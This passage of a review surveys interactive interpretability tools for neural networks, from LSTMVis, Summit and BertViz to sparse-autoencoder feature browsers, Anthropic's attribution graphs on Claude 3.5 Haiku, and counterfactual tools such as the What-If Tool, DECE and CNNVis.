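| Category | Question it helps answer | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input affect this prediction? | 40 |
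| Learned features | What has a neuron or layer learned to recognize? | 22 |
| Counterfactuals | What would have to change for a different output? | 8 |
| Explanation by example | Which training cases does the model treat as similar? | 7 |
| Model behaviour | How does the model react in a given situation? | 13 or 18 |

The survey gives two figures for model behaviour, and 18 fits its breakdown by type of interaction better. To explain learned features, a typical system shows the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly. Systems that explain model behaviour often combine several methods. For example, a system for a game-playing agent might group similar sequences of moves, then use attributions to show what the agent responds to in each group.

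Most systems that use feature attribution fix the method and its settings in advance. A few, including explAIner, let users change either. The study of fishing vessels checked an attribution against a second method, but users of the other systems can't do this when they suspect an attribution is wrong. Several systems also sum or average the attributions in a selected group. If the group mixes different cases, this can hide an interaction, just as averaging over the whole dataset can.

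### Observing, changing the input and changing the model

La Rosa and colleagues divide the systems by how much the user can change. In 37 of the 67, users can only observe. They can still interact by filtering, zooming, selecting cases and moving between explanations, but they can't create a new input or alter the network. Another 20 systems also let users change the input, and 10 let them change the model.

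The three kinds of interaction support different tests. A network's output is f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ are the weights. In an observation-only system, the user sees f(x, θ) for inputs the developers prepared. The credit analyst could spot the low scores at zero years, but she couldn't be sure that the zeros caused them, because self-employed applicants might also have lower incomes. Attributions would help, but only to the extent that the attribution method is faithful to the network.

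If she can change the input from x to x′, she can compare f(x′, θ) with f(x, θ). Suppose she changes the zero to eight years, keeps everything else the same and sees the score rise from 0.44 to 0.53. She then knows that the zero lowered this applicant's score, without relying on an attribution method. In one surveyed system, users erase parts of an image to see if the prediction changes. Another, Recast, suggests words to replace in a comment that a model has rated toxic and shows how each replacement would affect the rating.

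The result of this kind of test for one applicant may not hold for others, and editing a value can create a case unlike any the network was trained on, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The test also doesn't show how the network uses the value internally.

Changing the model can help with that. Suppose one neuron is active almost only for applicants with a zero in that field. The analyst could set its output to 0 and run the network again. If the scores of these applicants rise and the others stay the same, the neuron contributes to their low scores. If nothing changes, the network may not use the neuron to lower these scores, or other neurons may have the same effect.

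Some systems let users change attention weights, which control how much a network uses each part of the input, or remove attention heads, the components that compute those weights. ProtoSteer lets users edit the prototypes of a self-explainable network during training. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) shows an interface of this kind that keeps a history of all edits so that users can undo them. Another interface in the thesis lets users set the values of a network's internal dimensions and updates the other charts to match.

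Fewer systems support careful testing than these counts suggest. La Rosa and colleagues found only six that go beyond exploration to support the verification loop in Sacha and colleagues' process model. An input box lets users run an experiment, but they still have to decide what to change, how many cases to try and which result would count against the hypothesis.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

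The survey covers systems up to about 2022, before most research on the internals of large language models. Only ten of its 67 systems were for end users, and none of those ten covered learned features. Several newer systems let people examine or change the internal states of language models, and some are for people without technical training.

Steering is a common way to change a language model. At a given layer, the model represents a piece of text as a long vector h, its hidden state. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes how a second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites h as a combination of many features, only a few active at once. Each feature f has an activation z_f, which measures how strongly it is present, and a direction d_f in the space of hidden states. To steer the model, a researcher replaces h with h + α·d_f, where α sets the strength, and lets the model continue generating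 text.

The activation z_f can suggest what a feature represents, while steering can show whether the feature's direction influences the output. If a feature is active whenever a text mentions money, it may represent money. If adding its direction makes the model write about money, the direction also influences the output. In the survey's terms, a system that only displays z_f would count as observation, and one that lets users set α would count as changing the model.

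*ConceptViz* (2025) applies visual analytics to the concepts inside large language models. Its study with 12 participants examined how usable the system was and how well it helped people explore features, but not how steering affected their understanding or trust, according to *From Attribution to Action* (2026).

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets non-experts use activation patching in a web browser. In this technique, a researcher copies an internal state from the model's run on one prompt into its run on a similar prompt. If the output changes, the copied state carries information that affects the output. PatchLens displays the states as a grid, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the words closest to that state, and the user patches the model by dragging one cell onto another. One example is a test of which layers matter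 when the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

This lets people who can't program change the model, but they may not learn more as a result. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, another teaching tool, in a study with 61 non-experts and found no conclusive difference in how much participants knew afterwards.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes ELIA, a system that combines attribution heatmaps with two kinds of chart about a model's internal components. ELIA adds explanations written by an AI model and automatically checks their faithfulness. Spinner and colleagues encountered distrust, which these checks address more directly than background information about a method would. Participants in the ELIA study reached similar levels of comprehension regardless of their experience with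 language models. But they often relied on the person running the study for context, so the result may not apply to people who use ELIA alone.

People may also make little use of the option to edit. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and could then revise them. Those who saw a visualization based on the model's internals wrote an average of 1.64 different versions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. These counts don't measure whether the visualization led to better revisions.

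Developers still have to do much of the work of turning an analysis into an interface by hand. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that lists of features and diagrams of a network's components usually stay in the notebooks and scripts of a single study, where other tools can't search or combine them. It proposes a shared format that records what each component responds to, how it relates to other components and how a user could intervene on it.

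## What have interactive tools shown about the inside of neural networks?

A feature attribution links a network's output to its input without showing the computation in between. Researchers have built interactive tools to examine that computation, first for recurrent networks, which were widely used for text around 2016, then for image classifiers, and more recently for large language models. The tools display activations, or quantities calculated from them, and users look for meaningful patterns. Such a pattern shows what the network responds to, but users have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses the pattern.

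### Hidden states in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden state, a vector that depends on the new word xₜ and on the previous hidden state:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The network predicts the next word from hₜ, so any information it uses about the earlier words must be in that vector. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis* to find out what the vector holds in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network that retains information over longer stretches of text.

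LSTMVis plots each number in the vector, called a unit, as a line along the text. Several hundred lines are too many to read, so the user starts with a guess and selects a phrase to test it. She sets a threshold, and LSTMVis finds the units that stay above it for the whole phrase. She can also require the units to be below the threshold on the words just before and after the phrase, which leaves only those that switch on when the phrase starts and off when it ends.

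LSTMVis then searches the dataset, often more than a million words, for phrases with a similar pattern. For each candidate it finds the set S₂ of units that stay on throughout the phrase. It ranks candidates by the size of the overlap, |S₁ ∩ S₂|, and breaks ties in favour of those with fewer extra units. Suppose units 4, 17 and 52 are on during "a little prince". A phrase with only those three units on ranks above one with just 4 and 17, which has a smaller overlap, and above one with 4, 17, 52 and 80, which has an extra unit. The user sees the 50 best matches and can colour their words by part of speech or any other annotation. If nearly all the matches are phrases like "the old house", she may suspect that these units track noun phrases.

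Strobelt and colleagues studied an LSTM with 650 units per layer, which they had trained on newspaper text only to predict the next word. When they selected a noun phrase in their tool, almost all the matches were noun phrases, and selecting the start of a verb phrase mostly returned other verb phrases. This suggested that the network had learned to distinguish the two. They pointed out that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis, so they computed S₁ outside it for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data. A PCA projection of these sets separated the two kinds of phrase.

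The follow-up is a better test than the 50 best matches, because LSTMVis selects those for their similarity. But it still doesn't show that the network uses the distinction to predict words. To show that, Strobelt and colleagues would have had to switch the units off and check whether the predictions after noun phrases got worse.

They also found that the overviews they tried first, including projections of all the hidden states, revealed little on large datasets, although Shneiderman advises designers to put the overview first. Single units rarely had a readable meaning in text, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. Units were easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one unit could stay on for a whole chord progression.

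Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online before publishing their paper on it. It attracted about 5,600 visitors in the first week, but only a tenth of users tried the demonstration, and most of those used only the datasets from the introductory video. The best evidence of practical use comes from a genomics researcher, who noticed that one layer of his network used very few of its units and took this into account in later experiments.

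### Image classifiers: Activation Atlas and Summit

Overviews worked better for image networks. Two tools from 2019 provide them for InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Both rely on feature visualization, in which an algorithm generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. The image gives a rough idea of what that part responds to.

Researchers at Google and OpenAI developed Activation Atlas (Carter, 2019). *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes how it works. The developers ran a million photographs through an image-classification network and recorded the activations at one random position in each, producing a million vectors of up to several hundred numbers. They projected the vectors onto a plane with UMAP, laid a grid over it, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated an image for each average.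 They also estimated which class each cell supports most, by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the class's score, and labelled the cell with that class.

The result resembles a map. In a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and open water. The user can choose a class and fade out the cells that contribute little to it. For "fireboat", mostly windows, cranes and water remain in the middle layer. The window cells contribute even more to "streetcar", so the network seems to need the water to tell the two apart.

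One way to test this reading is to change the background of a photograph. The article describes a related case, in which adding a picture of a baseball can switch the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and uses an atlas to explain why. Changing the input doesn't by itself identify the internal features responsible. The atlas also has gaps, since it contains only activations from the sampled photographs. A smooth path across it, such as the one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the original activation space.

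Activation Atlas shows what each layer responds to, but not how one layer's features combine into the next layer's. *Summit* (Hohman, Park et al., 2019) added these connections. An earlier visual analytics system, CNNVis, also connected neurons across layers, but it didn't scale to datasets with many classes.

Summit works with channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position in an image. For each photograph of a class, it records the most strongly activated channels, then counts how many photographs each channel was recorded for. A channel's activation is a sum of contributions from channels in the previous layer, so Summit also records the five largest contributions for each photograph and counts those the same way. This produces a large graph with channels as nodes and counts as weights. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, then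 selects the most important channels for the class.

Hohman and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. It shows each channel as a generated image, drawn larger if the channel matters for more photographs, with lines to the channels that feed it. Pointing at a channel brings up the ten patches of real photographs that activate it most.

Hohman and colleagues expected the graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, to contain detectors for fish. Its early layers instead had detectors for fingers, hands and people, and fish scales appeared only in a middle layer. This happened because most of the training photographs of tench show a person holding up a catch. For comparison, the researchers looked at the lionfish, which people don't hold because its spines are venomous, and found no detectors for people.

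Hohman and colleagues concluded that the prediction "tench" depends on a feature for hands holding fish. The photographs and the lionfish make this plausible, but the graph ranks channels by how strongly they respond, not by their effect on the prediction. Summit also showed five channels, including one that responded to the edge of the picture, that were strongly active for every class although they detected nothing relevant. The researchers removed these channels because they wrongly looked important. To test their conclusion about "tench", they could have set the channel for hands holding fish to zero and measured whether the probability of "tench" fell.

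### BertViz and the dispute over attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text with attention. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention head calculates how much information to take from every token it can see. Token i has a query vector qᵢ, and every token j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. With d as the length of the keys, the attention weight and the head's output are

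αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)  and  outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so they are easy to draw and look like an explanation.

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which extends an earlier tool by Jones. One view draws lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger attention weights. A second shows all the heads and layers together, and a third shows the individual numbers in the queries and keys. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports an early finding, a head in the language model GPT-2 that attends mainly to the previous token. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) suggests using the views to detect bias and to locate heads that matter for a task.

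BertViz displays one text at a time. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots the queries and keys from many texts in a shared projection, so the user can see every head at once and zoom in on one. The plots showed recognizable shapes for several kinds of attention in the language model BERT and possible anomalies in GPT-2.

Researchers argued for several years about what attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the weights on a range of language tasks and found that they often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. They also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

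Different weights can give the same prediction. Suppose a network rates a film review by taking a weighted average of the values of three words, with −2 for "dull", −2 for "slow" and 1 for "film". Weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 give −1.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −1.4. Swapping the first two weights gives the same result, but a chart of the weights would then show "slow" as the most heavily weighted word instead of "dull".

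Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four tests:

- Give every word equal weight, to see whether attention matters for the task at all.
- Train the model several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
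- Freeze the weights from one trained model and use them in a simpler one, to see whether they carry useful information.
- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention.

They could sometimes train models with misleading attention, but the resulting weights did poorly in the simpler model. The original weights therefore contained information about the words that was missing from the alternatives. This weakens Jain and Wallace's argument, although it doesn't show that a large weight identifies the cause of a particular prediction. In the film example, both sets of weights describe the calculation correctly, so neither is the only possible account.

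*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the dispute was unlikely to end soon. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests also used recurrent networks with attention, whereas even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, each passing information to later layers. A thick line in BertViz reliably shows where a head takes information from, but not what the information is or whether the rest of the network uses it.

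### Sparse autoencoders and feature browsers

Research on language models has since moved from studying heads and single units to studying features. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal components and their connections. Researchers in this field had also found, as Strobelt and colleagues did in 2016, that a single unit rarely has just one meaning. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is represented by a direction that involves many units.

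Three concepts can share two units, for example. Let concept A have the direction (1, 0), B the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and C the direction (−0.5, −0.87). Anyone who looks only at the first unit sees it react to all three. A sparse autoencoder recovers the directions from examples. It learns the feature directions d_f and their activations z_f, which can't be negative, by minimizing

‖h − Σ_f z_f d_f‖² + λ Σ_f z_f

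The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the hidden state h, and the second penalizes activity. The penalty matters because the three directions add up to zero. The hidden state (−0.5, 0.87) could be B with an activation of 1, or A, B and C with activations of 1, 2 and 1. Both reconstruct h exactly, but the total activity is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so training favours the first. The features therefore depend on the assumption that few concepts are present at once, and the autoencoder will return sparse features even if the network doesn't work that way.

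An autoencoder can have millions of features, so people need a way to look them up. The website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature. The page shows the texts that activate the feature most, the tokens it makes more or less likely, how often it is active, and one or more labels written by a language model.

One such feature is active on about 1% of tokens. Its strongest examples are "cats" in a description of a disc covered with images of cats, "famine" in a sentence about photographing famine victims, and "police" in a sentence about videos of police using tear gas. The feature raises the probability of words such as "graffiti", "paintings" and "drawings". From these examples and words, a reader might conclude that the feature marks whatever a picture shows.

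The page has two automatic labels for the feature. One, "images or mentions of various specific subjects", is vague but roughly right. The other mentions animals, "particularly cats", as well as political figures and social issues. These appear in the pictures, but they aren't what the examples have in common. A user searching for cats could find this feature and wrongly conclude that it is about them.

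### Labels from language models

A language model can label a feature automatically by reading texts that activate the feature and describing what they share. There are too many features for people to label them all by hand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used up to 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to label 30 million.

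Researchers can check a label by giving it to a second language model and asking which texts should activate the feature. The score depends heavily on the choice of texts. If they include only the strongest examples and random text, "cats and political figures" could score quite well, because the random texts would contain few of either. Texts about cats without any pictures would expose the mistake. Ameisen and colleagues also found that features often respond weakly to unrelated things, which a label based on the strongest examples won't cover.

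Ameisen and colleagues also used a language model to score how interpretable their features were. The scores improved as the number of features increased, but they don't show what share of the labels are correct. In their own analyses, the researchers sometimes started with automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

People can also misinterpret features. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they thought one feature meant "the answer ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 followed it in the example texts. After running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that the feature actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature that seems to represent, say, a harmful request can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of inputs to test.

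Even when features are labeled correctly, a person still has to decide how to group them, because the relevant part of a feature's meaning depends on the prompt. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes as NDAG, three features respond to different uses of the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three because only the word's first letter matters in this context. They tried to automate such grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

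### From Dallas to Austin

Features show what a model represents at a given point in the text. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, connect features to describe how the model reaches its output. Summit uses the same name for graphs that summarize thousands of photographs by counting strong activations. Each of Anthropic's graphs instead describes a single prompt and estimates how much each feature contributes to the next.

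A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to calculate what the MLP layers would have produced. Researchers can replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and trace the calculation through its features, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes a hidden state. Each transcoder feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

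The transcoder makes errors, so for each prompt they add error nodes, which supply the missing amounts. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. With these two adjustments, the effects of one feature on another simply add up. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it adds 2 to the input of "say Austin".

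*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

An algorithm traces the contributions back from "Austin" and removes the nodes and edges that have little effect. The researchers then examine the remaining features in an interactive interface, label them and group those that play a similar role. One path leads from features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas". Another leads from "capital" to a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. Both paths lead to "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. The graph also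 has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the paths in the original model. They labeled and grouped the features first, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" also weakened "Texas", left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

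They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most persuasive result, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain why the model named the capital of California.

The interventions are stronger than ordinary changes in the model. To suppress a group of features, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its normal value instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Some effects on other features also follow automatically from how the intervention works, so Lindsey and colleagues relied mainly on changes in the model's answer.

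Other cases followed the same procedure. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and suppressing "rabbit" made it end the line with "habit". For 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would give. The graph correctly showed which digit would change, but not its new value.

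### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues say that, by their own judgement, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes from that quarter. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues report several results, which can't be combined into one percentage because they measure different things. In one test, they replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, without correcting the transcoder's errors. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

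Another measure is how much of the influence on an answer the graph can trace back to the words of the prompt. The influence of one node on another has to include indirect paths. If A is a matrix of the share that each node contributes to the next, regardless of sign, then the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. Here is a simplified Dallas graph with invented shares:

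| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Austin (the output) | 60% "say Austin", 30% "Texas", 10% error |
| "Say Austin" | 50% "Texas", 40% the word "capital", 10% error |
| "Texas" | 80% the word "Dallas", 20% error |

"Texas" influences the output directly and through "say Austin", so its total influence is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The word "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the word "capital" has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Together, the two words account for 72% of the influence on the output. The other 28% starts in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that comes from the prompt the replacement score, and it was 0.61 for one of their real graphs. Completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit when most of a node's input is accounted for, was 0.80 for the same graph.

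These figures are for full graphs, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. People work with reduced versions, and each reduction lowers the completeness. One graph for an acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in the papers are simpler still, because the researchers leave out parts they consider obvious.

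A transcoder can also reproduce a model's values through different steps from those the model uses. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps and hid the interaction. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this problem more generally by making the same change in the original model and in the model used to produce the graph. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

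Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also shows what information an attention head moves but not why. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku picks 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it answers "B" because a feature marks option B as correct. It doesn't show how the model recognized the correct option, since that happens in the attention layers. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention weights by pairs of features. BertViz users had been able to see the weights since 2019, but not the concepts behind them.

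### Who built the tools

Lindsey and colleagues consider the interface one of their most important contributions, because the raw data of a graph is "not particularly useful on its own". They estimate that a trained person using the interface can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, plus time for the interventions. They didn't measure this in a study, and the estimate applies to people who had helped develop the method. But their experience supports a basic assumption of visual analytics, that a correct computation is of little use until someone can explore the result.

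The interface came from a machine learning company rather than a visualization group, although some of its developers had long experience with interactive graphics. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, who worked on Activation Atlas, co-wrote both papers from March 2025. LSTMVis and Summit came from university researchers who specialize in visualization or work closely with people who do.

Outside researchers can now use the method as well. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the public version to Decode Research and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Neuronpedia hosts an online graph explorer. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes graphs for models with public weights, displays them in the same interface as the original papers, and lets users set features to any value and observe the output. Users can therefore find a pattern and test it by intervention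 in the same software, whereas LSTMVis users had to leave the tool to test a hypothesis.

Visualization researchers have also begun to build on sparse autoencoders. In ConceptViz, the user names a concept and the tool helps find the features that match it. An attribution graph instead starts from a prompt, and the user must work out which concepts are involved.

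## How do people use interactive tools to test and repair models?

Lindsey and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most people who work with models test them more simply, by changing an input and running the model again. To fix a fault, they have to correct the data, retrain the model or edit it. Interactive tools help with different parts of this work, and only some published reports measure whether the model improved.

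### Counterfactuals and distance

Users who ask for a counterfactual explanation generally want the closest input that changes the output. Finding it is an optimization problem. Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, give the formula that Wachter and others proposed for it:

argmin_c max_λ λ(f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

Here x is the original input, c is a candidate, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalizes a candidate for missing y′, and the second penalizes it for moving away from x. As the weight λ grows, the first term rules out candidates that miss y′, leaving the closest one that reaches it. Unlike a LIME coefficient, the result involves no approximation, and anyone can check it by running the model on c to see that the output changes.

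Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2·income + savings ≥ 10, with both amounts in units of €10,000. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 2·3 + 2 = 8 and needs two more points. If she raises her income by a and her savings by b, she needs 2a + b ≥ 2.

With straight-line distance, √(a² + b²), the smallest change is a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, which means €8,000 more income and €4,000 more savings and has a length of about 0.89. If the distance is the sum a + b, that change has a length of 1.2, and the smallest change is to raise income alone by 1, or €10,000.

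The scale of each feature also matters. Many systems divide a change by how much the feature varies among applicants. If the standard deviation is 1 for income and 4 for savings, raising income by 1 still counts as a distance of 1, but raising savings by 2 counts as only 0.5. The closest counterfactual is then €20,000 more savings. All three answers describe the bank's rule correctly, but the advice depends on the distance measure, which is a good reason to show the applicant several counterfactuals.

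### Finding faults with the What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents a Google program for testing models without writing code. Users load a trained model and some data, edit a record and see the new prediction. They can also open a partial dependence plot, which shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies.

The What-If Tool finds a counterfactual for a given record by searching the loaded records for the nearest one with a different prediction, rather than constructing a new one. For a numeric feature, the distance between two records is the difference in their values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two random records share a value, so a mismatch adds more distance when most records have the same value. The tool sums these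 distances by default, but users can switch to straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

A real record describes a person who could exist, but it may differ from the original in several ways. In an example with US census data, a neural network gave one person a score of 0.336 for earning at least $50,000 a year. Raising this person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991. Yet the nearest person whom the network classed as a high earner had no capital gains, was slightly younger and worked longer hours.

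The partial dependence plot explained the apparent contradiction. The network treated small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income. Zero, the value in 90% of the records, indicated neither. Someone who only made the edit might have concluded that higher gains always raise the score.

Wexler and colleagues also describe two faults that users found in their own models. A researcher editing records for a model in production noticed that the plot for one feature was always flat, although the feature should have mattered. The researcher fixed a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the deployed model. In the other case, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher because a bug had swapped the first and last measurements in its data. Its error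 scores had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared both the training and test data.

Wexler and colleagues give no error scores from before and after a fix, so the size of any improvement is unknown. But users could confirm both faults in the code, so these cases are stronger evidence than an expert's impression that a tool was helpful.

Students at MIT trained a linear classifier to imitate the Boston police's decisions about whom to search or frisk, using records of stops from 2011 to 2015. For many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input, ahead of age, gender and race. To extend this finding from their classifier to the police department, they would have to show that the classifier imitates the decisions well and that officers with high search rates weren't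 just handling different kinds of stops.

The What-If Tool can also make one kind of repair itself by changing a model's threshold, the score above which it answers yes. A user of the census model might ask for demographic parity, which requires similar percentages of men and women to receive the positive prediction. The tool then raises the threshold for men and lowers it for women. The network's scores stay the same, so any fault in how it calculates them remains. Parity can also reduce accuracy, because more men than women in these data have high incomes.

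### Testing a rule with DECE

DECE constructs new records and returns several at a time. It looks for a set of candidates that minimizes

L = L_valid + λ₁ L_dist + λ₂ L_div

L_valid falls to zero once every candidate has the desired prediction, even if some only just cross the threshold. L_dist is the candidates' total distance from the original. L_div becomes more negative as the candidates move apart, which rewards variety. DECE then repeats the search with only a few features free to change, and converts the results to realistic values, such as a whole number of pregnancies.

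Users can lock a feature or limit its range. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented student whom an admissions model rejects. He locks his university's rating, which he can't change, and asks for 15 counterfactuals. More than half of them require a test score he considers out of reach, so he caps his GRE and TOEFL scores, locks his grades as well, and searches again. In one of the new counterfactuals, his GRE score rises from 310 to 317, his TOEFL score rises from 96 to 100, and he gets a stronger recommendation letter. The model would accept him with these changes, but a university that doesn't use the model might not.

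DECE can also test a general claim about a model by searching for counterfactuals within a group. In another scenario, a medical student supposes that a diabetes model classes everyone under 40 with a glucose level below 100 as healthy. The model does class all 167 such patients in the data as healthy. But DECE constructs hypothetical patients within the same limits whom the model classes as diabetic, so the rule can fail for patients outside the data.

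She adds limits on body mass index and family history score. The remaining counterfactuals have unusually many pregnancies, so she limits those too. The last ones have a blood pressure of zero, which probably stands for a missing value, like the false zeros in the bank's records. After she excludes implausibly low blood pressure, 86 patients remain and DECE finds no more counterfactuals in the group. This supports the rule but doesn't prove it, because DECE searches by small steps along the gradient and can miss a counterfactual.

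The student still sees that low blood pressure pushes the model towards predicting diabetes. She tries a model trained on cleaned data, finds the same pattern, and reads that nerve damage from diabetes can lower blood pressure. She accepts this as new knowledge. Trying the second model was a good check, but she found the medical explanation after seeing the pattern, and it would need evidence from patients.

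The third scenario concerns a credit model trained on 1,000 people. Among fairly wealthy applicants who want to buy a car, the model approves all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women, so comparing approval rates would hardly raise concern. In the counterfactuals, however, the model refuses men only at loans above 10,000 Deutschmarks, while it refuses some women at loans below 6,000. Men in this group therefore have a much larger margin before the model turns them down.

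The scenario ends with its fictional developer deciding to look for bias in the training data. Cheng and colleagues wrote all three scenarios to demonstrate the system, and they report no repaired model in any of them. They also interviewed three medical students who had tried the system for 20 minutes. Two found it easy to use, and the third at first misread one of the displays.

### Restarting a failed training run with CNNVis

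*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, an interactive tool that led to a change in a real network. The team developed it over a year with six deep learning researchers, three of whom were co-authors. It groups similar neurons and layers, shows the image patches that activate each group most, and draws the connections between groups. Users can colour these connections by weight or by how much the weights are still changing.

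One of the researchers changed the output function and the loss function of an image classifier, and training stalled at a loss of about 2.0, far from a good result. He printed a lot of debugging information and eventually gave up. Later, in CNNVis, he coloured the connections by their rate of change and saw that the weights below the top two layers had almost stopped changing. When he coloured the connections by weight, he saw that nearly all the weights were negative. He also found groups of neurons with zero activation for every class, and the share of such neurons increased from layer to layer.

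These observations fit together because the network used the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 2 and 1, with weights of −0.5 and −0.3. Their weighted sum is −1.3, so the neuron outputs 0. If the first weight changes to −0.4, the sum is −1.1 and the output is still 0. Small changes like this don't affect the loss, so the training algorithm doesn't adjust the weights.

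The researcher added batch normalization, which shifts and rescales a neuron's sums across a batch of images before the ReLU. If the sums for three images are −1.3, −0.9 and −0.5, subtracting their average gives −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The third image now produces a positive output, so the weights can change again.

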